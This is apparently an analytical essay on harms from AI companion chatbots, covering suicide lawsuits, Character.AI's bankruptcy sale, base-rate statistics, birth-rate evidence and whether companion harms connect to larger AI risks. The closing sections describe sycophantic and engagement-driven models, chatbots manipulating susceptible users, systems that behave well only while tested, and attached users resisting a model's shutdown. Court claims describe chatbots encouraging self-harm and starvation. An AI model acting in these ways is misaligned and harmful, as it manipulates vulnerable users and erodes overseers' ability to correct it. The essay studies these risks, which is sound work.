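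Another widely quoted figure, that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did, is much weaker evidence. ChatGPT writes longer messages than most teenagers, and a reply urging someone to call a suicide hotline also counts as a mention.

OpenAI denied responsibility, saying in its formal answer to the suit that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had got around its safeguards. This doesn't necessarily contradict his parents' account, because a chatbot can recommend a hotline at one point and give dangerous information at another.

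In an August 2025 statement, *Helping people when they need it most*, the company acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and can weaken in longer ones. This matters for companion use because people who confide in a chatbot tend to have long conversations with it.

### Suits by states

Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI in January 2026 and filed an unredacted complaint in October. *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026) describes several examples from 2025. One chatbot allegedly insulted a user who was unhappy with their appearance and recommended starvation, and another allegedly encouraged self-harm in a user who was considering it.

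It isn't clear how these chats came about. If investigators posing as users produced them, they show how the app would respond, but not that a child had such a chat. The complaint also cites a March 2025 email in which a user reported to Character.AI's help centre that a chatbot had become aggressive and told them to kill themselves. One email can't show how common such replies were, but it would be evidence that the company had received a warning.

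In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. According to *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026), Florida claims that ChatGPT contributed to mass shootings and suicides, and wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. Eight more states followed on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia.

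*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that these eight suits mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. The states cite suicide, violence, delusions and bad medical advice, and describe sycophancy and imitated emotion as ways of making users dependent. They also complain about AI agents that commit computer crimes, so the suits cover both emotional harm and a loss of control over AI systems. The states share lawyers and large parts of their complaints are identical, so the suits are not eight independent investigations.

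Private suits against OpenAI also continue. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the plaintiffs, filed one that week over the death of Mathias Habib, aged 15. It alleges that three months of philosophical conversations with ChatGPT convinced him that life was suffering. His lawyers stress that he had no history of mental illness and that police found no family or emotional cause. The lack of a psychiatric history is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found that about half of the people who died by suicide in 27 states had no known mental health condition.

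| Case | Chatbot | Main claim | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia, October 2024 | Character.AI (companion) | Contributed to a 14-year-old's suicide | Court allowed most claims; settled January 2026 |
| Raine, August 2025 | ChatGPT (general assistant) | Contributed to a 16-year-old's suicide | Alleged; OpenAI denies responsibility |
| Kentucky, January 2026 | Character.AI (companion) | Encouraged suicide and self-harm, including among children | Alleged |
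| Florida, June 2026 | ChatGPT (general assistant) | Contributed to shootings and suicides | Alleged |
| Habib, October 2026 | ChatGPT (general assistant) | Contributed to a 15-year-old's suicide | Alleged |
| Eight states, October 2026 | ChatGPT (general assistant) | OpenAI misled the public about safety | Alleged |

### What a case can establish

A single case can be enough to show that a safeguard failed, and how. If the logs show that software flagged hundreds of messages and nobody stepped in, OpenAI has a problem to fix, even if such cases are rare. Air accident investigators likewise can recommend replacing a faulty part after a single crash.

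It is much harder to establish that someone would have lived without the chatbot. Sewell and Adam were both struggling with their mental health, and a conversation can reflect a person's despair or deepen it. A jury can decide that a product was a substantial cause of one death, but that finding would apply only to that death.

Court cases can't show how often chatbots contribute to suicide either, because lawyers choose the ones with the most damaging transcripts. They also can't show whether chatbots have raised the total number of deaths, because a product can kill some people while saving more. Early airbags killed a number of children but saved more people than they killed, and manufacturers redesigned them instead of removing them.

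### How many deaths to expect anyway

About 14 Americans in every 100,000 die by suicide each year. If 20 million people used a chatbot and died at that rate, the number of suicides among them in a year would be:

20,000,000 × 14 ÷ 100,000 = 2,800

That is how many deaths to expect if the chatbot had no effect. Some of these people would have talked to it in their last week, and some of the transcripts would be distressing to read.

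The figure depends on the users' ages. In CDC data, the annual suicide rate was 9 per 100,000 among people aged 14 to 18 in 2021, and about 19 per 100,000 among those aged 25 to 34 in 2022. At those rates, 20 million users would include about 1,800 suicides a year if they were all in the younger group and 3,800 if they were all in the older one. If each of Character.AI's 2.1 million American accounts for minors belonged to a different teenager, the rate for 14- to 18-year-olds would imply about 190 suicides a year among them, even if the app had no effect.

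Now suppose that the chatbot raised its 20 million users' suicide risk by 5%. It would cause 140 extra deaths a year, but that would raise the US total of about 49,000 suicides a year by only 0.3%. A flat national rate therefore can't show that chatbots are safe.

Because of self-selection, comparing users with everyone else could mislead in the other direction. If users' suicide rate was already 20 per 100,000 before they started, then 4,000 deaths would be normal for this group, and anyone comparing them with the general population would wrongly attribute 1,200 of those deaths to the chatbot.

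A company with tens of millions of users could do better by introducing a new safeguard in stages. It could give the safeguard to a random ten million people a year before another ten million. An independent body could then check both groups against death records. At the national rate, each group would have about 1,400 suicides, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 11%. Delaying a promising safeguard would be hard to justify, but companies often release changes gradually anyway. They could also measure more common outcomes, such as whether people in crisis contact a helpline.

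OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or more than a million people a week, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Researchers would therefore have plenty of such people to study, and a small improvement in how the model answers them could matter a great deal.

### People who say a chatbot saved them

In *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (2024), Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika. Thirty of them (3%) reported that the chatbot had stopped their suicidal thoughts.

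This evidence deserves as much attention as the lawsuits, and similar caution. Nobody can check what these students would have done without Replika, and suicidal thoughts often pass. About 13 million American adults seriously consider suicide in a year, roughly 270 for every person who dies by suicide. At that ratio, the expected number of deaths among 30 people with such thoughts is about 0.1 a year, though the students may have been at higher risk than most. Their relief was still valuable, but it would be wrong to count them as 30 lives saved.

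Surveys also miss people who died after a chatbot encouraged them, while lawsuits miss people whom a chatbot talked out of suicide, because they have no reason to sue. Comparing the 30 students with the families in court therefore can't show whether chatbots save more people than they harm. The same chatbot could easily do both, for example by comforting one lonely student and agreeing with another who thinks everyone would be better off without them.

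### When a company takes a companion away

Companies have also hurt users by withdrawing companions, the danger that Knox and colleagues foresaw. These withdrawals are natural experiments because the company chooses the date. If distress among users suddenly rises that week, unrelated break-ups are unlikely to explain it.

Replika removed sexual role-play in February 2023, around the time Italy's data protection authority acted against it over risks to children. Many users said their companion had become cold or turned into someone else. Moderators of a Replika forum on Reddit posted suicide prevention resources. In March the company restored the feature for people who had joined before February.

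De Freitas and colleagues studied the episode in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024). Users who felt their companion's identity had changed were more likely to mourn it and to value the new version less. In further experiments, companion users said they felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend, and expected to mourn it more than other products. This helps explain why users could grieve over a change to one feature. But people who post on a Replika forum are probably more attached than most, and people's predictions of how they would feel about a loss can be wrong.

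The restriction probably also helped other users, since complaints of unwanted sexual advances fell afterwards. Turning the feature off by default might have protected them while keeping it available to people who wanted it.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o, the model behind the sycophancy episode, from ChatGPT's menu when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Some users protested that they had lost a friend or partner, and others missed the way it wrote or helped them work. OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days, then withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026 after about two weeks' notice. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users were choosing it each day by then. That was still hundreds of thousands of people, and only subscribers could choose it.

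Tech Justice Law's cases also concern GPT-4o, and they call its design defective. The warmth and agreement that protesters missed may be part of what the families in those cases say was dangerous. OpenAI could hardly have satisfied both groups. A longer phase-out, with help for people who were struggling, would have eased some of the grief without keeping the model permanently.

Users' distress after a companion is withdrawn doesn't show that it was good for them. Researchers would have to follow users for months to find out.

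Character.AI withdrew open-ended chat from under-18s in November 2025, which offers a better chance to do this. The company called its measures "extraordinary steps" (Giella, 2026, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). It first limited minors to two hours a day and then reduced the limit, which gave them some time to adjust.

Because the rule depends on age, researchers could compare users who were a month short of 18 when it took effect with users who had just turned 18. The two groups should be very similar, except that only the younger one lost its companions. If the younger group slept better and saw more friends by the following spring, that would be good evidence that open-ended chat had been harming them. If they were lonelier, the policy would look much less wise. The comparison would last only until the younger users turned 18, unless researchers used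 a wider age range. False birth dates would also weaken it, as would teenagers switching to an app with looser rules.

### The sale of Character.AI

Adult users nearly lost their companions too. When Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, it warned in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it would wind the platform down if nobody made a workable bid. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). The company had also been spending more on computing alone than it took in, so the lawsuits can't fully explain the bankruptcy.

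The first bidder for the platform was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed one day before Character.AI named it in court. Harrison Dupré reports that the judge made Character.AI reveal that a New York investment firm, Octave Advisors, was behind the company. The opening bid was $10 million and included no privacy limits on the buyer, according to Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*. The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected because the sale would include private conversations, many of them with children.

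Smirks and Pangs won the auction in December with a bid worth over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney will pay another $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the company's technology and other intellectual property. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the buyer will keep the platform running but will not receive under-18 accounts or their data. The court still has to approve both deals at a hearing on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete them around 31 December.

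For adults, deleting the stored conversations that the attorneys general want to protect would keep them from the new owner but erase much of the companion. A character needs those conversations to recognise its user. Users can export their chats or delete their accounts before the sale closes. An exported chat might help another app imitate the character, but users can't take Character.AI's model with them, and the new owner could replace that model at any time.

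## Arguments about how much these harms matter beside catastrophe

People in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to help others, often choose what to work on by asking how large a problem is, how neglected it is and how tractable it is, meaning how much progress extra work would bring. EA Forum's *ITN framework* credits this test to Holden Karnofsky, who developed it around 2013 to guide charitable giving. Owen Cotton-Barratt turned it into a formula in late 2014, which the careers charity 80,000 Hours uses:

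good done per extra dollar = scale × tractability × neglectedness

- **Scale** is the good done for each per cent of the problem solved.
- **Tractability** is the percentage of the problem solved for each per cent added to the resources.
- **Neglectedness** is the percentage that one more dollar adds to the resources.

Suppose a problem gets $50 million a year and solving all of it would save a million healthy years of life. An extra $1 million raises the budget by 2%. If each 1% increase solves 0.1% of the problem, the extra money saves 2,000 healthy years. If the problem already got $500 million a year, the same $1 million would save only 200.

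*Against neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours gives too much weight to how neglected a problem is. A field may be neglected because nobody has found anything useful to do in it, and a crowded field may still have proven programmes that need money.

### Applying the test

Companion harms reach many people. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), at Elon University, found that 27% of American adults who use the internet have social interactions with chatbots, though Pew asked more narrowly about companionship and found 4%. The longer trials mostly found small average effects or none, so most of the damage probably falls on a small minority. Extinction caused by AI is still hypothetical, but it would kill everyone alive and prevent all later generations. By scale, existential risk matters far more unless its probability is tiny.

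Ten years ago, catastrophic AI risk was much more neglected than companion harms. That is less clear now that AI companies employ safety teams and governments test their models. Companion harms have also attracted trial lawyers, journalists and dozens of state attorneys general, but hardly anyone studies some important questions about companions. A long-term trial of sexual role-play, for example, could teach people more than further articles about Character.AI.

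Companion harms look more tractable than extinction risk. A company can give a new safeguard to a random half of its users and find out within months whether they sleep better than the other half. Someone working to prevent extinction can test whether a method catches a deceptive model in the laboratory, but can't observe whether the method has made extinction less likely.

### Leventov's case against AI partners

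Roman Leventov argued in 2023 that effective altruists were badly underestimating the harm from AI romance. He was about 75% confident that AI partners, if they spread quickly without regulation, would damage society about as much as unregulated social media had. He expected apps to offer lifelike faces and voices, long memories and human-level emotional intelligence within two or three years. Companions with voices, memories and animated bodies have since become common.

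He illustrates his argument with an imaginary man between 16 and 25 who can't find a girlfriend, perhaps because he has acne or lost his confidence after a bad first experience. The man tries an AI girlfriend, falls in love and stops looking for anyone else, telling himself that he has to concentrate on college. After a year he feels he is missing out and ends the relationship. Six months later he starts dating, but the women he meets are slow to reply and seem dull compared with the chatbot. By then AI partners have improved, so he goes back to one. He is fairly content, though sad that he won't have children.

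Leventov thought there would be fewer couples and births if a noticeable share of young men ended up like this, though he didn't claim every user would. He thought defenders of AI romance should have to show this outcome was unlikely. He proposed that companies accept no new users under 30, with exceptions for some clinical conditions and for people whose psychotherapist recommends an AI partner.

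The argument holds only if the AI partner replaces a human one. Someone who treats it as a kind of pornography, or keeps it alongside a girlfriend, can still have a human relationship. Leventov replied that people have long fallen in love through letters and online chat, and that people in love don't look for anyone else. Commenters also doubted that fewer romances must mean fewer children, since some people already raise a child with a friend.

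Many objected to the remedy more than to the forecast. They argued that it would keep young men frustrated for the sake of the birth rate, and that the same reasoning could justify restricting contraception or heavily taxing people without children. Leventov had an answer to part of this, since the man in his story wanted children and the chatbot stopped him from having them. Whether a policy respects people's choices then depends on whether we count the choice the man makes at 19 or the one he would endorse at 40.

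Another commenter objected to the comparison with social media. Researchers dispute whether social media causes anxiety and depression in teenagers, and even if it does, the commenter ranked that harm far below neglected diseases and the possible suffering of huge numbers of conscious AI systems. On this view, even if Leventov is right that AI partners will be as bad as social media, that would not give effective altruists a reason to work on them.

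Leventov answered that social media weakens a society's ability to discuss and decide what to do about AI, so it affects the larger problem too. He also pointed out that nearly every cause looks small beside the suffering of conscious AI systems. His point about social media could change the ranking if true, but the main concern would then be AI partners' contribution to catastrophe rather than their harm to lonely young men. His point about conscious AI is fair, but it doesn't affect the comparison with neglected diseases.

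Another reply was that AI companions may be a brief stage before superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If superintelligence goes well, it could repair any damage the companions had done, and if it goes badly, that damage will hardly matter. This argument is reasonable for someone who expects superintelligence within a few years, but someone who expects it in 2060 has to take seriously what 30 years of AI romance might do.

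### What birth rates show so far

National birth statistics, a partial check on Leventov's forecast, show no sign of the effect yet. Hamilton, Osterman and Gregory (2026), in *Births*, report that the United States had 53.1 births per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44 in 2025, 23% fewer than in 2007. Most of that fall came before AI companions were popular. The rate has dropped by an average of about 1.4% a year since 2007 and dropped by about 1.3% in 2025, so the decline hasn't sped up.

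The fall in 2025 was concentrated among young people, who use companions most, but this is weak evidence that chatbots caused it, because the decline has been steepest among young women ever since 2007. In 2025 the rate fell by 6% among women aged 20 to 24 and rose by 3% among those aged 30 to 34.

An effect on births could easily be too small to see. Pew found that 7% of Americans under 30 use chatbots for companionship. If a tenth of them never had children as a result, and would otherwise have had the average number, births would eventually fall by about 0.7%, which is half of an ordinary year's decline.

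South Korea shows that births can rise while AI companions spread. According to The Korea Times' *Births in Korea jump 12.2% in September, fastest nine-month growth on record* (2026), births there have risen for 27 months in a row and were 14.3% higher in the first nine months of 2026 than a year earlier. Officials credited more marriages, more people in their thirties and more positive attitudes to having children. The fertility rate is still only about 0.9 children per woman, and companions might be lowering it slightly, but other influences are clearly much stronger.

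Caixin Global's *The AI Economy Is Accelerating the Global Baby Bust* (2026) makes a broader argument, in which companions are one of several causes of falling births. It argues that chatbots and other personalised entertainment take up time, and that parents spend more on education because they expect their children to compete in a job market full of AI. This extra spending would lower births even if nobody formed a romantic attachment to a chatbot.

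The closest causal evidence concerns smartphones. From June 2007 to February 2011, Americans could use an iPhone only with AT&T, whose network didn't reach every county. Myers and Hooper (2026), in *Is the iPhone Birth Control?*, compared 914 counties where AT&T covered over 90% of people with 1,399 where it covered under 10%. They estimate that iPhone access cut births by 4.5–8.0% among women aged 15 to 19 and by 3.2–6.6% among those aged 20 to 24, with smaller effects at older ages. This would explain 33–52% of the fall in the overall birth rate between 2007 and 2011. Surveys from the period suggest that people were seeing each other less in person, watching more pornography and having less sex.

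The covered counties were much more urban, and the recession came in the same years, so the two groups might have diverged anyway. Myers and Hooper reweighted the uncovered counties to resemble the covered ones, and found no such effect for the networks of Verizon and Sprint, which didn't yet offer the iPhone. In *Did the iPhone Cause the Baby Bust?*, Dowd praises their careful work but isn't convinced, and warns about the appeal of simple stories. Euronews (2026) describes a study of 128 countries by Hudson and Moscoso Boedo, which also concludes that smartphones accelerated the fall in teenage births.

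If these studies are right, Leventov's general idea is plausible: a device that makes being alone more enjoyable can reduce births within a few years. They don't show that AI companions will do the same. Nearly everyone in America got a smartphone, while far fewer have an AI partner, and those who do already had a phone that gave them a reason to stay home.

*Secret Soulmates* (Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues, 2026) also provides some direct evidence about couples. It surveyed 2,431 American adults aged 18 to 30 who were dating, engaged or married, and found that 15% regularly talked to a chatbot that simulated a romantic partner. The table shows the estimated chance that a person's human relationship scored highly, adjusted for age, education and a few other characteristics.

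| Human relationship | Regular users of AI partners | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Highly stable | 28% | 42% |
| High-quality communication | 74% | 82% |
| Highly satisfying | 57% | 49% |

Regular users also reported slightly more sex with their human partner, which would be unexpected if the chatbot were replacing that partner. Their higher satisfaction came only from questions about physical intimacy. Willoughby and colleagues suspect that users feel better temporarily because they take their difficulties to the chatbot and never resolve them. They acknowledge that they can't distinguish this from people in troubled relationships turning to chatbots for comfort using a single survey. Two institutes that promote marriage published the report, and its title and conclusions are more negative than its mixed results. Because everyone surveyed had a partner, the survey can't show whether single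 people have stopped looking for one.

*The Arc of Artificial Romance* did include single people, though only 16 young adults took part. The paper reports that AI relationships raised their expectations of future partners and gave them the confidence to wait for someone who would treat them well. Leventov's young man also ends up with higher standards, but they ruin his chances of finding a partner. A woman who turns down a bad boyfriend because an AI relationship raised her standards may marry later and be better off.

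For this reason, the number of births is a poor measure of harm. The American teenage birth rate has fallen by 72% since 2007, and few people regret it. A better measure is whether people have the children they want. Euronews reports a recent doubling, to 0.41, in the gap between the number of children German women want and the number they have, although a government researcher attributes the current decline in births to people postponing them. If that gap grew faster among companion users than among similar people who don't use them, that would be much better evidence for Leventov's argument than any national birth rate.

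### Seduction and subversion

Pataranutaporn and Mahari argue in *We need to prepare for ‘addictive intelligence’* that people worry too much about "subversion rather than seduction", meaning AI systems escaping human control rather than people choosing AI over one another. They consider the second danger no less urgent. In their view, a companion draws its charm from everything people have ever written and also does as it is told. They doubt that anyone can meaningfully consent to such a relationship when the alternative is often to have nobody.

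Pataranutaporn and Mahari cite their analysis of a million ChatGPT conversations, in which sexual role-play was the second most popular use, as evidence that this is already happening. That doesn't fit well with OpenAI's research, which found that even among heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, most rarely or never showed any given sign of emotional use. Even a million conversations can be unrepresentative if the people who supplied them were unusual. Pataranutaporn and Mahari were also struck by how little interest lawmakers took in these harms, but the lawsuits by American states have since made that complaint out of date.

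Their argument supports more research on companions, but it doesn't show that seduction is as serious as subversion, because they don't say how bad each could get or how likely it is. They are right that people can neglect a danger because it is pleasant. People would resist an AI system that attacked them, but users who are happy with their companions won't ask anyone to intervene.

A New York Times essay of November 2025 about the film "Her", in which a man falls in love with his computer's operating system, called the loss of human connection the real existential threat. In AI safety, "existential" has a different meaning and refers to extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The essay's claim makes more sense as one about losing what makes a human life worth living, which could happen even if the population stayed at eight billion.

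Someone can believe that a world without friendship would hardly be worth saving and still think extinction is the more urgent risk, because people in a lonely society could return to human relationships and would have a long time to do so. If every woman had one child on average, each generation would be about half the size of the one before, and the population would take ten generations, or roughly 300 years, to fall from eight billion to eight million. Communities that avoided AI partners would also go on having children. The loss of connection would be existential in the AI safety sense only if something made it permanent, such as a government or an AI system that prevented people from going back.

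The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Companion Piece*, takes both dangers seriously but ranks them in the opposite order from Pataranutaporn and Mahari. He expects companies to use what they know about each person to keep them engaged, even more than social media does. He calls this a very real concern but far from his biggest, because the harm should grow gradually and people can fix it once it becomes clear. He also thinks a companion that is good for its users could survive in the market, a point on which Sotala and Raemon disagreed.

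Zvi is less worried about sex than about the rest of the companion experience, and notes that few teenagers in Common Sense Media's survey used companions for romance or flirting. He is amused by people who dismiss the danger from machines that could outthink everyone and then panic about AI girlfriends. He argues that if society is that easy to ruin, they should be at least as worried about other things.

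He partly concedes the limits of his view that society will muddle through. Developers test models mostly without personalisation, so they may not see how a companion behaves once it has gathered a lot of information about its user. He also agrees with the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that nobody built defences against AI-induced psychosis in advance, and he expects real damage before any defences exist. Even if society does muddle through, the people hurt first could be badly harmed.

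### An illustrative calculation

A rough calculation shows why so many people in AI safety put extinction first. All the inputs in this table are invented for illustration. A "healthy year" means a year of life in full health, and losing a tenth of one is roughly comparable to a year of mild depression.

| | Companion harms | Extinction caused by AI |
|---|---|---|
| People harmed | 1 million (1% of 100 million users) | 8 billion |
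| Loss for each person | 0.1 healthy years, every year | 40 years of life, once |
| Probability | Certain | 1% over 20 years |
| Average loss per year | 100,000 years | 160 million years |

The last figure is 8 billion people times 40 years times a 1% chance of extinction, divided by 20 years. It is 1,600 times the loss from companions, and it leaves out people who might have been born later. The two losses would be equal if the chance of extinction over the 20 years were about 6 in a million.

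Changing the companion figures has a limited effect on the comparison. If companions had a billion users and harmed 5% of them, the annual loss would be 5 million healthy years, which would equal the expected loss from catastrophe if the chance of catastrophe were about 3 in 10,000. The calculation also ignores the benefits of companions. Under the original figures, if another 1% of users each gained a tenth of a healthy year, the net loss from companions would be zero, although some users would still be harmed.

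The table measures the size of the problems but not how much a dollar would reduce them, so it wouldn't settle where the next dollar should go even if every figure were correct. If $10 million paid for a safeguard that prevented 5% of the companion harm for 20 years, it would save 100,000 healthy years. To do as much good, $10 million spent on AI risk would have to remove one part in 32,000 of the extinction risk, lowering it from 1% to about 0.99997%.

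That may be easy if the money pays for research that every major laboratory adopts. But most research projects change nothing, and some safety work could make matters worse, for example by helping companies build more powerful systems sooner. Nobody can measure the probability of catastrophe, let alone a change of one part in 32,000 in it. The donor is therefore comparing a fairly good estimate of a modest benefit with a guess about a possibly enormous one.

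For a researcher, the choice also depends on skill. A clinical psychologist who has spent ten years studying adolescent loneliness could probably run an excellent trial of AI companions but might be mediocre at AI control research. A machine learning engineer might be in the opposite position. These differences in skill can easily outweigh the differences between causes that the formula measures, unless one cause really is a thousand times better.

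### Objections to ranking by expected loss

Many people distrust any argument that multiplies a small probability by an enormous loss. Someone could invent a disaster, give it a one-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone and demand money to prevent it. This is a good objection to probabilities with no evidence behind them, but a 1% chance over 20 years isn't tiny by everyday standards, since people buy fire insurance against smaller risks. To reverse the ranking by size in the table, a sceptic would have to be confident that the chance is below 6 in a million, and it is hard to see what evidence would justify that confidence either. The objection is stronger against claims about what one more dollar achieves, because those rely on minute changes in the probability.

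Another objection is that some duties don't depend on what would do the most good. When Meta's written rules allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children, the company had to change them, even if its staff could have done more good working on something else. Donating to research on extinction wouldn't have made up for leaving the rules in place. This argument is convincing for companies and the regulators responsible for them, but it has less force for a donor who has harmed nobody and can choose freely whom to help.

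Most of the people who would die in a catastrophe within 20 years, the risk in the table, are alive today, so it is inaccurate to describe the choice, as people sometimes do, as one between present victims and hypothetical future ones. The difference is that Megan Garcia can describe what happened to her son, while nobody can name the people a catastrophe will harm or say whether anyone will be harmed.

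The harms of AI companions can be measured and reduced now. A company that stops its characters from begging users to stay can check whether users leave more easily, and correct its mistake if the change backfires. Work on preventing extinction gets much weaker feedback, so people could spend years on something useless without finding out. This is a strong reason to fund specific, tested improvements to companions. But if society can see and fix these harms later, that also strengthens the usual argument for putting extinction first, which is that nobody would be left to correct the mistake. That argument is more persuasive for the few people who can work on preventing extinction than for a legislature, which can pass a law on companions without giving up other work.

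## Whether companion harms are an early form of larger AI risks

Ranking companion harms against extinction makes sense only if they are separate problems. If they share causes, work on companions could also reduce the larger danger, and even a weak connection would matter. In the earlier illustrative calculation, the safeguard for companion users would do twice as much good if it also removed 1/32,000 of the extinction risk.

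Companion harms are plausibly connected to larger AI risks in four ways. Companions may be a small example of AI systems trained towards the wrong goal. Users' attachment to a chatbot may make it more persuasive, or lead them to oppose switching a model off. People may also slowly hand over their relationships and decisions to AI until they have little influence left.

### Training towards the wrong goal

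AI safety researchers call a system misaligned when it pursues something other than what people want from it. Training a companion on ratings or return visits can misalign it with its users' interests, so that it keeps someone up too late, for example. Researchers fear the same failure in far more capable systems. A misaligned system that runs a bank or an army could do much more damage and might resist correction.

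Chatbots do have this problem, and OpenAI's sycophantic update is one example. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic (the developer of Claude) and outside researchers, tested whether a standard reward model would correct a related fault, taking over a user's judgement. The study used 360 artificial prompts that invited Claude to do this, for instance by asking it what to do. Claude wrote 32 replies to each, and the reward model, which was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, picked the best. Choosing from more replies barely changed how often the chosen reply took over the user's judgement, so the reward model neither caused the fault nor removed it.

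The best objection is that many companions aren't misaligned with their owners. If a company wants users to keep coming back and they do, its system is working as intended. Better alignment techniques could even make matters worse for users by letting the company tune its characters more precisely. OpenAI's update is a better example of misalignment because OpenAI didn't want the flattery that resulted, but users noticed it within days. Safety researchers worry most about a system that detects when it is being tested and behaves well until the test is over. The simulated chatbots that manipulated only susceptible users come closer to that, though they learned whom to manipulate and had no plan to deceive a tester.

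### Whether attachment makes a chatbot more persuasive

If people listen more to a chatbot they like, whoever controls a popular companion could influence millions of votes or purchases, and so could the model itself if it had goals of its own.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, ran the most realistic test so far. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. After everyone had four weeks to get used to it, some participants received a version with secret instructions to argue against their views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. A second group used the normal version for eight weeks and then had one conversation with a chatbot that argued openly.

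| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open argument |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| Change in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point (not significant) | 21 percentage points |

The hidden persuasion had little effect, partly because the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten people never encountered it. But even people who heard the argument shifted their views by only about 0.07 SD. Those who had trusted the chatbot beforehand shifted slightly more than those who hadn't (0.060 against 0.021 SD), but the difference could easily be due to chance. People given the persuasive version also rated it as more biased and were less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues add that even a small effect could matter in a close election.

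Experiments on warmth point the same way. In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), 407 people decided whether to approve a flood-barrier budget that experts had recommended for a fictional city. An assistant then argued against the experts. It was most persuasive with a neutral tone and explanations that weren't tailored to the person's job or hobbies. Warmth alone made it less persuasive, and warmth with tailoring did no better than the plain version. However, the warmth consisted of greetings, praise and emojis, which is very different from friendship.

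Two other experiments are more ambiguous. *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026) gave 360 people one of eight chatbot personalities and found no effect on their donations to charity. People who trusted the chatbot more tended to give more, but trusting people may just be more generous. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki, 2025) offers some evidence that rapport makes chatbots more persuasive. Participants changed their minds most when they had an icebreaker session and a second chatbot in the discussion appeared to be persuaded.

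None of these experiments used a companion that participants had chosen and grown fond of. Closeness also takes time to develop. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days, and found that repeated conversations did more than personalisation to change how close people felt to it. A single session would therefore miss much of any effect that closeness has.

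Rapport might also affect what people do more than what they think. According to *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), the conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that changed behaviour most. Providing information explained the changes in opinion but not in behaviour, so something else must have moved people to act. But there is little evidence so far that attachment makes a chatbot unusually persuasive.

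### Attached users and the off switch

A developer may one day have to withdraw a model because it is dangerous, and users attached to it could delay the withdrawal. Knox and colleagues describe an empathic shutdown problem, which can begin with one person who won't switch off a companion. Many such people could become a political force. Protests over GPT-4o helped keep it available to subscribers for another six months, which would have been a serious delay if the model had been dangerous.

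Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, suggests that bonds with AI could lead people to campaign publicly for AI systems. Attached users might side with companies and workers whose income depends on AI. Jedlička thinks it is just as plausible that people who feel AI limits their freedom would turn against it. If both happen, attachment would make the politics of AI more bitter without necessarily protecting AI systems.

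It also matters whether users are attached to a character or to the model, because they can copy a character's description into another app but can't take the model with them. Sharma and colleagues found that most strong attachment in Claude conversations was to the AI system, not to a character the user had invented.

On the other hand, the most capable models, which are the most likely to be dangerous, are mainly general assistants, and people may be less attached to these. De Freitas describes research in which ChatGPT users, unlike Replika users, felt less close to the chatbot than to people in any of their relationships. The people who defended GPT-4o were also opposing a product decision, not an emergency measure. Someone who fights to keep a chatbot they see as a friend might give it up after learning that the same model had helped a terrorist. OpenAI also eventually withdrew GPT-4o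 despite the opposition. Finally, a dangerous model might never reach the public, and so have no attached users to defend it.

### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control even if no AI system seizes it and no person misuses one. Most accounts of AI catastrophe involve one of these two events.

The argument is that institutions serve people reasonably well today because people vote and choose what to buy, and because institutions need people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to pass it on. If AI does these jobs better and more cheaply, institutions lose much of their reason to look after people. A company that keeps humans in charge then loses business to one that doesn't, and a government that lives on taxes from AI profits has less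 need to please its citizens. Each loss of human influence makes the next more likely, since companies that grow rich from AI can spend the money on changing laws and public opinion. Eventually, people might be unable to secure even food and energy, without anyone having planned it or any AI system having rebelled.

Companions belong to the cultural part of this argument. Kulveit and colleagues point out that few people can get limitless affection and patience from other people, whereas AI can supply both. They worry that in a world full of AI friends, advisers and therapists, people would have less say in how their culture changes, though they don't think such a world would obviously be bad in itself. Until now, a harmful ideology has depended on human followers, and a community it ruined could no longer spread it. AI systems could keep such an ideology going whatever it did to people.

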